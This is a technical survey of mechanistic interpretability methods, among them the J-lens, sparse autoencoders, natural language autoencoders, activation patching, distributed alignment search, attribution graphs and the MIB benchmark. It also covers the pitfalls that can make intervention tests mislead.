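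Even a readout with the right words doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct lookup or a shortcut. Some readouts make no sense. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives useful results only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the lens cannot read.

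### J-space

A ranked list has no natural cutoff and tends to include near-duplicates. If the vectors for "spider" and "spiders" point in nearly the same direction, both will rank high whenever one does. A researcher who wants an inventory of the concepts in an activation needs a way to count each concept once.

It would be natural to write the activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, but there are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in the residual stream. Almost any activation can then be written as such a sum, and in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors, with no negative weights. For an activation h and a limit k, the decomposition looks for weights c_i that minimise

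‖h − Σ c_i v_i‖²

with every c_i at least zero and no more than k of them above zero. They typically set k at 25 or lower, because beyond roughly that number an extra J-lens vector improved the fit no more than a random direction would. An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds a good approximate solution by adding vectors step by step.

J-space is the set of all points that such a combination can produce exactly. It is a collection of many narrow cones, one for each choice of k tokens. It isn't a flat subspace like a plane through the origin, because adding two of its points can give one that needs up to 50 vectors. An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to it, and the remainder lies outside.

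At every layer, the J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, after allowing for what random directions would capture. To test whether this small component contributes heavily to the model's answers, researchers need experiments that swap J-lens directions and see whether the answer changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary instead of borrowing the model's. It is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum

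h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where the d_i are directions it learns during training, b is a constant and the strengths f_i are nearly all zero for any one activation. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many directions at once. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. One feature might be strong in text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another at the end of a quotation.

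Features can represent things that have no single-token name, but they come without labels. A person or another model has to look at the passages where a feature is strongest and propose a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this the slowest stage and the point where the process becomes less reliable. Training a large set of features also takes a lot of compute, and the set can have unpredictable gaps. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to find more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

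### Turning an activation into a sentence

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. It usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token. The activation replaces that token's vector, and the verbalizer then writes a description.

The difficulty is to train it without knowing what the right description is. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, solved this by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt vector, the two models train together to reduce the average of

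‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. Together they form a natural language autoencoder. The researchers measure its success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. After preliminary training on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, the fraction was 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

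This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle settle on a private code. The preliminary training and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text keep the descriptions in English, but they still contain falsehoods. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, a verbalizer might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right when the details were wrong, and that a claim repeated at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Identifying intermediate steps requires accurate details, however, since 21 and 22 have the same theme.

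A verbalizer might also only work out what text the model was reading and comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this possibility with copies of one model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The text was the same for three copies, but the verbalizer produced three different answers, so it must have been drawing on the activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen3-8B, on tasks such as identifying a writer's native language from an essay in English. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with a few verbalizations than with the essay. This suggests the activations held a conclusion Qwen could not readily report, though the verbalizer is also a language model and might have drawn part of the conclusion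 itself.

An activation oracle is a variant that answers a specific question about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a lightly retrained copy of the model, with the activation added into its processing at the placeholder. Asking a question makes the answers more focused, but the question also indicates to the oracle what kind of answer is expected.

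In 2026, researchers tested whether these tools could reveal the steps a model takes when it solves a maths problem in a single pass. They gave three open models about 900 easy competition problems, roughly 600 from American middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools, and asked for an immediate answer. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which raised the scores slightly. They then used the tools to describe in words the activation at the last position before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the descriptions. Gemma 3 27B answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 3.3 70B 18%. On the 123 easiest problems, each got 45 right. The autoencoder for the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, was much less informative.

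| What the description contained (123 easiest problems) | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, anywhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps towards it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of steps | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

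One of the best results came from a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's description included the formula for slope, the value 14/7 and the answer 2. Such cases were rare. For Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, the graders found only two descriptions containing a mistake that plausibly accounted for the answer.

Right answers came with more signs of reasoning than wrong ones. This could be because the tool was picking up real steps, or because the verbalizer was guessing the problem and the answer and then inventing steps between them, which is easier when the answer is right. To see how far invention could go, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor usually rebuilt the activation less accurately from a single invented description than from the real one, but just as accurately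 from the best of ten.

The reconstructions were also too coarse to capture fine detail. One problem was to work out how many cans of soup a dollar buys at 24 cents each. When the researchers varied the price, the average activation across the variants was closer to each individual activation than any of the three autoencoders' reconstructions were. An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B wrote out steps for the same problem and got the right answer, 4, but it divided 100 by 25 rather than the actual price of 24. On other problems, the oracle wrote fluent solutions with the correct answer even when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong.

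These results don't show that the steps were absent. The models may have guessed many of the answers without taking any steps, and they may not have determined the answer by the layer the researchers read. Better autoencoders might give better results. For now, a fluent description of intermediate steps is a reason to look for those steps with another method.

### A value that is readable but not used

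Even a perfect reading leaves open whether the network uses the value. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on a task with an obvious sequence of steps. A small transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counting from zero on the right, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The formula is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

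where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are 16¹ = 16, then 255 / 16 ≈ 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is 15.

They trained three 10-layer networks from scratch on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, then tested them on number-base pairs held out from training. Average accuracy was 99.83%, so the networks had not simply memorised the test pairs. They then trained linear probes for each quantity in the formula, and the values seemed to appear in the formula's order. At the position of the digit D, a probe for B^D reached an R² of 1.00 at the first layer. Probes for N / B^D, before and after rounding, reached 0.96 two layers later. The probe for the final answer did best near the end of the network, at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94.

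A regression on the raw values of N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so simple correlations with the inputs don't fully explain the probes' results. But probes could also read the quotients well from untrained networks with random weights. At the position of D, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score for the quotients and a perfect one. A random network already mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, so a probe with hundreds of weights can find a combination that tracks the quotient.

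To find out what the networks used, Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to the position of D. Accuracy was 99.83% with only the first layer blocked, 73% with the first two blocked, and 32% with all ten blocked. It was still 99.75% with the last six layers blocked, but fell to 35% with every layer except the first blocked. The outputs therefore depended mostly on what they read from that position in the very early layers, rather than in the later layers where the quotients were most readable.

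The decisive experiment was an interchange intervention, which replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with what they would read there in a second problem, the donor. Suppose the original problem asks for the digit at position 1 of 255 in base 16, and the donor has 100 in place of 255. The donor's quotient is 100 / 16 = 6.25, so its answer is 6. If the output positions were reading the quotient from the position of D, the network should answer 6 after the replacement. In all three networks, the answer never changed when the donor differed only in N or only in B. When the donor differed only in D, the answer changed to the donor's in 99.84% of cases. Quotients could be read from the activations at the position of D, but the output positions used that position only to determine which digit to report.

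Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention routes that was enough to do the task. The routes they found used about 28% of the possible connections between positions and still gave 93.4% accuracy. N, B and D reached the output positions along mostly separate routes and came together only there. The pattern was almost identical in the three networks. Of the 18 connections the search found in any of them, 17 appeared in all three.

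The study does not rule out that the networks use the formula, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the steps might take place there. A small network trained on one task also can't show how often the same thing happens in a large language model. But if Darade and Thorat had stopped after the probes, they would have reported a staged calculation at the position of D, supported by excellent scores.

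A J-lens readout is more likely than a probe's to be causally relevant, because the J-lens is built from the effects of small changes. But those effects are averaged over other texts, so a word in the readout may play no part in the current task. For example, "Spanish" appeared in the readout while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a Spanish passage, but the model still continued in Spanish when "Spanish" was replaced with "French".

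## Changing activations to see what they do

Replacing "Spanish" with "French" is an intervention on the network. The researcher pauses a forward pass, overwrites some of the activations, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Intervention methods differ in which activations they overwrite and what they put there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the result as an indirect effect:

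IE = m(v) − m(v′)

Here m is a score computed from the model's output, v is the activation's natural value on the input, and v′ is the replacement. If a model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 on the spider prompt and 0.2 after the change, the indirect effect is 0.7. Different choices of v′ make different components look important.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing something from the activations to see what fails, much as neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. Researchers might ablate a single attention head, one of several copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel in each layer. They run the prompt once normally and once with the head's output replaced, then compare the answers.

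Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. If the output contains a large constant on every prompt, later layers may rely on that constant, and removing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation avoids this by using the head's average output over a data set. But the average of the head's outputs for "spider", "dog" and "crab" may be a vector that the network never produces, so resample ablation uses the head's actual output on some other input.

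A researcher can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v, such as the J-lens vector for "spider", the new activation is

h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

which has no component left along v.

If removing a component changes the answer, the model needed that component. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how the model uses it. If the answer stays the same, the component may still normally help produce that answer, because other components sometimes take over when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

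### Activation patching

Activation patching is the same copying between runs as in an interchange intervention, but it doesn't require a prediction from a high-level model. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The procedure is:

1. Run the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one.
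3. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other layer and position of interest.

Both prompts ask for a location, in the same language and with the same grammar, so a patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the landmarks. To find where the network represents the language of the prompt, the researcher would pair the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation. Ablation cannot isolate one difference in this way, because removing an activation removes everything it carries.

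Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour we want to explain, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary for that answer.

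Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" if it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so noising identifies both. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising the head has no effect because the neuron then receives "Nobel" together with a random word.

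The reverse happens when either of two components is enough by itself, as with a head and its backup. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one doesn't remove the answer, because the other still produces it. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss some components.

Denoising the neuron also brings in the results of the clean run's earlier computations. A successful patch late in the network may have copied a finished answer, so the choice of source run is very important in an arithmetic test.

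### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads from the patched one. Suppose patching component A and patching a later component B both change the answer. A may affect the answer only through B, or A may affect it directly while B amplifies or dampens the result. Ordinary patching gives the same pattern in both cases.

Path patching separates them by changing only what one component, the receiver, gets from another, the sender. The researcher runs the base prompt with the sender's output taken from the source prompt and the components between the two frozen at their base values. This gives the output the receiver would produce if only that connection had changed. The researcher then runs the base prompt again, inserts that output at the receiver, makes no other changes, and records the answer. If A affects the answer only through B, patching the direct path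 from A to the output has no effect.

This is precise but slow, because a network has far more connections than components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole residual stream vectors, moving on to heads and other small parts, and testing paths last.

### Steering and lens-coordinate swaps

Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher picks a direction v and adds a multiple of it to the activation:

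h + αv

α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations at the positions of the user's message, the model reported lightning when it had to name the thought and did not mention it earlier in its reply.

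Steering shows what a direction can do when someone adds it. For testing reasoning it is often more useful to exchange a concept that is already there for another, which is what the lens-coordinate swap does. The formula is

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

In the spider prompt, h is the activation at some layer and position. V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The vector c holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in h. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which computes these amounts from h by least squares. The function σ swaps the two amounts. The difference σ(c) − c is the change needed in each amount, and multiplying it by V gives the corresponding change in h.

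Suppose c = (3, 0.5), so h contains three units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant". Then σ(c) = (0.5, 3) and σ(c) − c = (−2.5, 2.5), so the swap subtracts 2.5 units of the spider vector and adds 2.5 units of the ant vector. It doesn't change the part of h at right angles to both vectors, which might include "legs" or the grammar of the sentence.

The pseudoinverse is needed because the two vectors overlap. If both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, the dot product of h with the ant vector is 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.3, 1.8 of which comes from "spider". The pseudoinverse removes the spider contribution and returns the correct ant coefficient, 0.5.

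Gurnee and colleagues used the swap to test whether different parts of the model read the same vector. They made the same swap, from "France" to "China", on prompts about France's capital, language and continent. All the answers changed to the ones for China.

### Choices that change the result

A researcher has to make several decisions before running any of these experiments, and some of them can reverse the conclusion.

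One is how to score the output. A common measure is the logit difference, the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted answer before softmax turns scores into probabilities. Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Probability can miss components that work against that answer, because it has almost no room to fall if the corrupted run has already pushed it close to zero.

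Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of making the corrupted prompt. An influential earlier study had added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Its results suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in feed-forward networks in its early and middle layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak, around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", the peak almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

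"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" suggests that noise may put the network into states it never reaches on real text. Some of its evidence comes from sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". One head helps by signalling that "John" occurs twice. Adding noise to the second "John" largely removed that signal and made the head look harmful. The paper recommends replacing the word with a similar real one instead of adding noise. This seems right for tests of reasoning too, since the aim is to learn what the network does with inputs it can handle.

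Token position matters because two prompts may not line up. When texts differ in length, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) copies activations only at the positions they share, counted from the start. But if one prompt has an extra word near the beginning, its eighth token may correspond to the other's seventh, and patching position by position will put activations at the wrong tokens. Using prompts whose tokens line up avoids this problem.

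Researchers have to compromise on how many layers to change. If they swap "spider" for "ant" at only one layer, later layers may compute "spider" again from the prompt. Swapping across many layers prevents this, but it may reach layers that already prepare the output, so that the patch changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues made the France swap at every position across a band of intermediate layers.

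Finally, a stronger change can make more swaps succeed, but it gives weaker evidence about how the model normally works. The France experiment was part of a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, in which 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the model's top choice. When the researchers doubled the change, 101 succeeded. However, doubling the spider swap above would leave −2 units of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant", amounts that the network may never produce by itself. Failures were most common where the lens had found little of the original concept. Countries worked best and number words worst, so either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens vectors for number words poorly match its representation of them. A failed swap of 21 for 13 would be ambiguous in the same way.

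### Scoring a whole hypothesis

A successful patch shows that an activation matters for an answer. To test whether a network follows a particular procedure, the researcher has to use that procedure to predict how each patch will affect the answer, then compare the prediction with the result. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a procedure like this, written as a high-level causal model, is an accurate simplification of the network.

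An alignment map connects the high-level model to the network. For each variable in the high-level model, it specifies a part of the network's activations and a function that converts those activations into values of the variable. The map for the bracket problem might assign the bracket sum to 50 directions in the residual stream at layer 20, at the position of the closing bracket. If two inputs with different bracket sums produced identical activations in those directions, no function could recover both sums from them, and the map would fail.

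Given a map, the researcher makes each interchange intervention in both the high-level model and the network, and compares the answers. The two rarely agree every time, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of interventions on which they do:

IIA = (number of swaps where the network gives the predicted answer) / (number of swaps)

The table below shows eight swaps of the bracket sum. The network's answers are invented for illustration.

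| Base problem | Original answer | Sum copied in | Predicted answer | Network's answer | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 49 | 13 | 33 | 33 | yes |
| (3 + 5) × 4 + 1 | 33 | 10 | 41 | 33 | no |
| (6 + 2) × 3 + 5 | 29 | 11 | 38 | 29 | no |
| (9 + 1) × 2 + 8 | 28 | 12 | 32 | 28 | no |
| (7 + 8) × 0 + 6 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| (5 + 9) × 0 + 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| (6 + 15) × 5 + 1 | 106 | 21 | 106 | 106 | yes |
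| (2 + 9) × 3 + 4 | 37 | 11 | 37 | 37 | yes |

The network agrees with the prediction on five of the eight pairs, so IIA is 62.5%. But in the last four rows the predicted answer is the same as the original one, so a swap with no effect would score 50%. Only the first four rows are informative, and the network agrees with the prediction on one of them, for an IIA of 25%.

More generally, let u be the share of pairs whose predicted answer doesn't change, and s the success rate on the rest. If the network keeps its original answer whenever it should, then IIA = u + (1 − u)s. If u is 0.9, a hypothesis that fails every informative test still scores 90%. A reported IIA therefore means little unless it comes with u or the score of a patch that should do nothing.

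### Learning where a variable is

Early studies looked for the alignment map by testing groups of neurons (the individual numbers in a hidden vector) and keeping the group with the highest IIA. This method fails if the network spreads each variable over many neurons and uses each neuron for several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons hold

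h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and copy h₁ from source to base on the hypothesis that h₁ stands for p. The prediction is "true", since p is now 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false".

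The network does represent p and q separately, but along directions rotated 20° from its neuron axes. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20° recovers p and q exactly. If the researcher rotates both activations, copies the first coordinate and rotates back, the neurons' values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum now exceeds 1.8, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. The swap is

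h_new = R⁻¹(M R h_source + (1 − M) R h_base)

where R is the rotation, M keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, 1 − M does the opposite, and R⁻¹ rotates back. The researcher chooses many pairs of inputs, calculates the answer the high-level model predicts for each, and adjusts R by gradient descent until the network gives those answers as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

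Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly on objects that were not in its training data. The natural hypothesis is that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

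At the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this hypothesis in its best setting. The best alignment found by searching over groups of neurons scored 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. For a rival hypothesis whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, DAS scored at most 0.52, about chance for a yes-or-no task. These figures are somewhat generous because they are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation, but DAS had the same freedom to fit the rival hypothesis and still failed.

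The researchers trained another rotation to test whether the part representing "the left pair matches" could be split into parts that each represented one object. It could not, with an IIA of about 0.51. They repeated the test on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect alignment, with an IIA of 1.00, for the variable "the first word implies the second". But that part split almost perfectly into two, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The perfect alignment therefore did not show that BERT had computed the relation between the words, because BERT was representing both words separately at that point and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation.

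Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale*. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter chat model that is now well behind the state of the art. They told it to answer yes if a price fell within a given range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. They extended DAS to learn the number of directions each variable needs as well as the directions themselves, and compared four causal models that would each solve the task perfectly. They also used random rotations to find out how high IIA would be without a real alignment.

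| Hypothesised variable | Best IIA | Random rotation, about |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random rotations score higher for the last two hypotheses because more of the swaps for those hypotheses leave the predicted answer unchanged. The score of 0.72 is only 0.12 above that baseline, whereas the checks against the limits score 0.36 and 0.40 above theirs. The two successful hypotheses are compatible because a model with only the lower-limit variable checks the upper limit in its final step.

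The alignment also carried over to new inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where IIA was 0.95. When they changed the required output from yes and no to true and false, the best score was 0.83. A rotation that only pushed the model towards the word "yes" should have failed that test. On a thousand problems that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that the model often used the same variables and made its errors elsewhere.

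IIA was highest around the tenth of the model's 32 layers, at a token shortly after the price. It dropped over the next few tokens and rose again at the last one, apparently because the model copied the result forward. A researcher who tested only the tokens in between would have missed the variable.

### Attribution graphs

With DAS, the researcher has to propose the variables. One way to look for them on a single prompt is an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their estimated effects on one another and on the output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025.

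The researchers first build a replacement model. They train a substitute, called a transcoder, for the transformer's feed-forward networks because those networks are hard to interpret. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses its features to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward network and all later ones.

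Because the predictions are imperfect, the researchers add the missing part back as a fixed error term at each layer and position for the prompt under study. They also hold the attention weights, and the factors that rescale each activation, at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

Freezing these parts makes the effects easy to calculate. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions. The edge from feature s to feature t is

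edge = a_s × w_st

where a_s is how active s is and w_st is the total weight of all the direct routes from s to t. If a "spider" feature has activity 5 and its weight to an "eight" feature is 0.6, the edge is 3. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt produces far too many edges to read, so researchers drop the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

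The resulting graph leaves several things out. Because the attention weights are frozen, it can show that information about "legs" reached the end of the spider prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. Error terms have a measurable size and effect but no interpretation, so a chain that passes through one includes an unexplained step. Inactive features don't appear, even if their inactivity determined the answer. Each graph also directly describes the model's processing of only one prompt.

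The replacement model matches the original's output because the error terms force it to, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The transcoder could have learned a direct association from "webs" to "eight" where the original network goes through "spider", or the reverse. A path in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and only interventions on that model provide evidence about how it works. A researcher can suppress the original model's "spider" feature and check whether the features downstream of it weaken and the score of "8" falls. If the hypothesis is right, putting an "ant" feature in its place should raise the score of "6".

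### Comparing the methods

Researchers need to know which of these methods give correct results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them on the same models and tasks. Half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The other half tests methods for finding single variables of a causal model. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about John and Mary.

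To score a circuit, they leave it intact and patch everything else with activations from a counterfactual input, one that usually has a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that they have patched every component. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. (This is faithfulness to the network's behaviour, which is separate from the faithfulness of a written chain of thought.) They measure f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and report the average distance from 1, so a lower score is better.

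Patching each connection separately takes a forward pass for each one, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects. It multiplies the change in an activation by how sensitive the output is to that activation. The estimate is poor when the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation, so a refined version averages the sensitivity over several points between the original activation and its replacement. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, the variant that averages over changes to the input did best overall. For arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, its distance from 1 was 0.00, against 0.75 for random circuits. On harder school science questions, it was 0.22, against 0.74. They did not test attribution graphs, which use a different method despite the similar name.

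Mueller and colleagues trained a small network to implement a known circuit, then scored how well each method ranked true connections above false ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A version of attribution patching that averages over changes to the activations inside the network scored highest, at 0.81. The variant that had done best overall scored 0.71. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28. The researchers had run it on fewer examples to save time, but they also note that the effect of removing one connection can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many together.

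For single variables, DAS was the most successful method. On multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis was that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS found the position variable with an average IIA of 79% across layers, and 96% at the best layer. Selecting individual neurons averaged 56%, and selecting sparse autoencoder features averaged 48%. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. DAS had an advantage because it could construct new directions to fit the causal model, while the other methods could only choose among existing ones. The comparison also covers only variables that a researcher has already named, so it isn't evidence against using sparse autoencoders to discover unexpected ones.

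Swapping the entire activation vector at the best layer scored 100% for the letter of the answer, but this success is as trivial as that of the full-sum model in GPT-2. For the position variable, where a copied answer counts as a mistake, the same swap scored at most 69% in Gemma.

The least successful case was two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. For 17 + 25, a swap that removed the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method got above chance in Gemma, and the best result in Llama was 66%. Perhaps these models add without carrying, or they may store the carry in a curved form that a rotation cannot isolate, so DAS would miss it however long it trained.

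## How an intervention test can mislead

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can mislead if it learns curved maps as well as rotations, because a flexible enough map can produce the predicted answers by itself, whatever the network does. The definition of causal abstraction permits any map that can be reversed after the swap, and curved maps may be useful because a rotation cannot isolate a carry that a model stores in a curved form.

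### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that the network gets the task right. It also assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and has, for each possible answer, some activation that produces it. Finally, it assumes that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.

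Suppose a network solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by multiplying out the bracket, so it never needs to add 4 and 17. Because its activation differs from the activation for every other problem, a flexible function can identify the problem from it, compute 21 and put that value in a separate coordinate. When the researcher replaces the 21 with 13, the reverse function can convert the result into an activation that makes the remaining layers output 33. This is the output expected from a network that uses the sum in the bracket, but here the functions did the arithmetic and the network only produced the answer.

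Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations had a much lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the non-linear maps scored close to 100% in all three. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

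They then tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but those with 160 million and 410 million do. Before any training, all four aligned almost perfectly with the algorithm. The largest starts to get the sentences right around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. The IIA of a rotation followed the model's performance much more closely.

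Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose procedure they knew. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects match. They trained one network to compute the two "ands" and join them, and another to compute "A or C" and combine it with B. At the second layer, rotations gave an IIA of about 100% for the procedure each network had been trained to use. The other procedure scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the two procedures scored almost the same.

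One response is to allow only rotations, which worked here. But some models store variables non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much freedom a map should have. Even with rotations, IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

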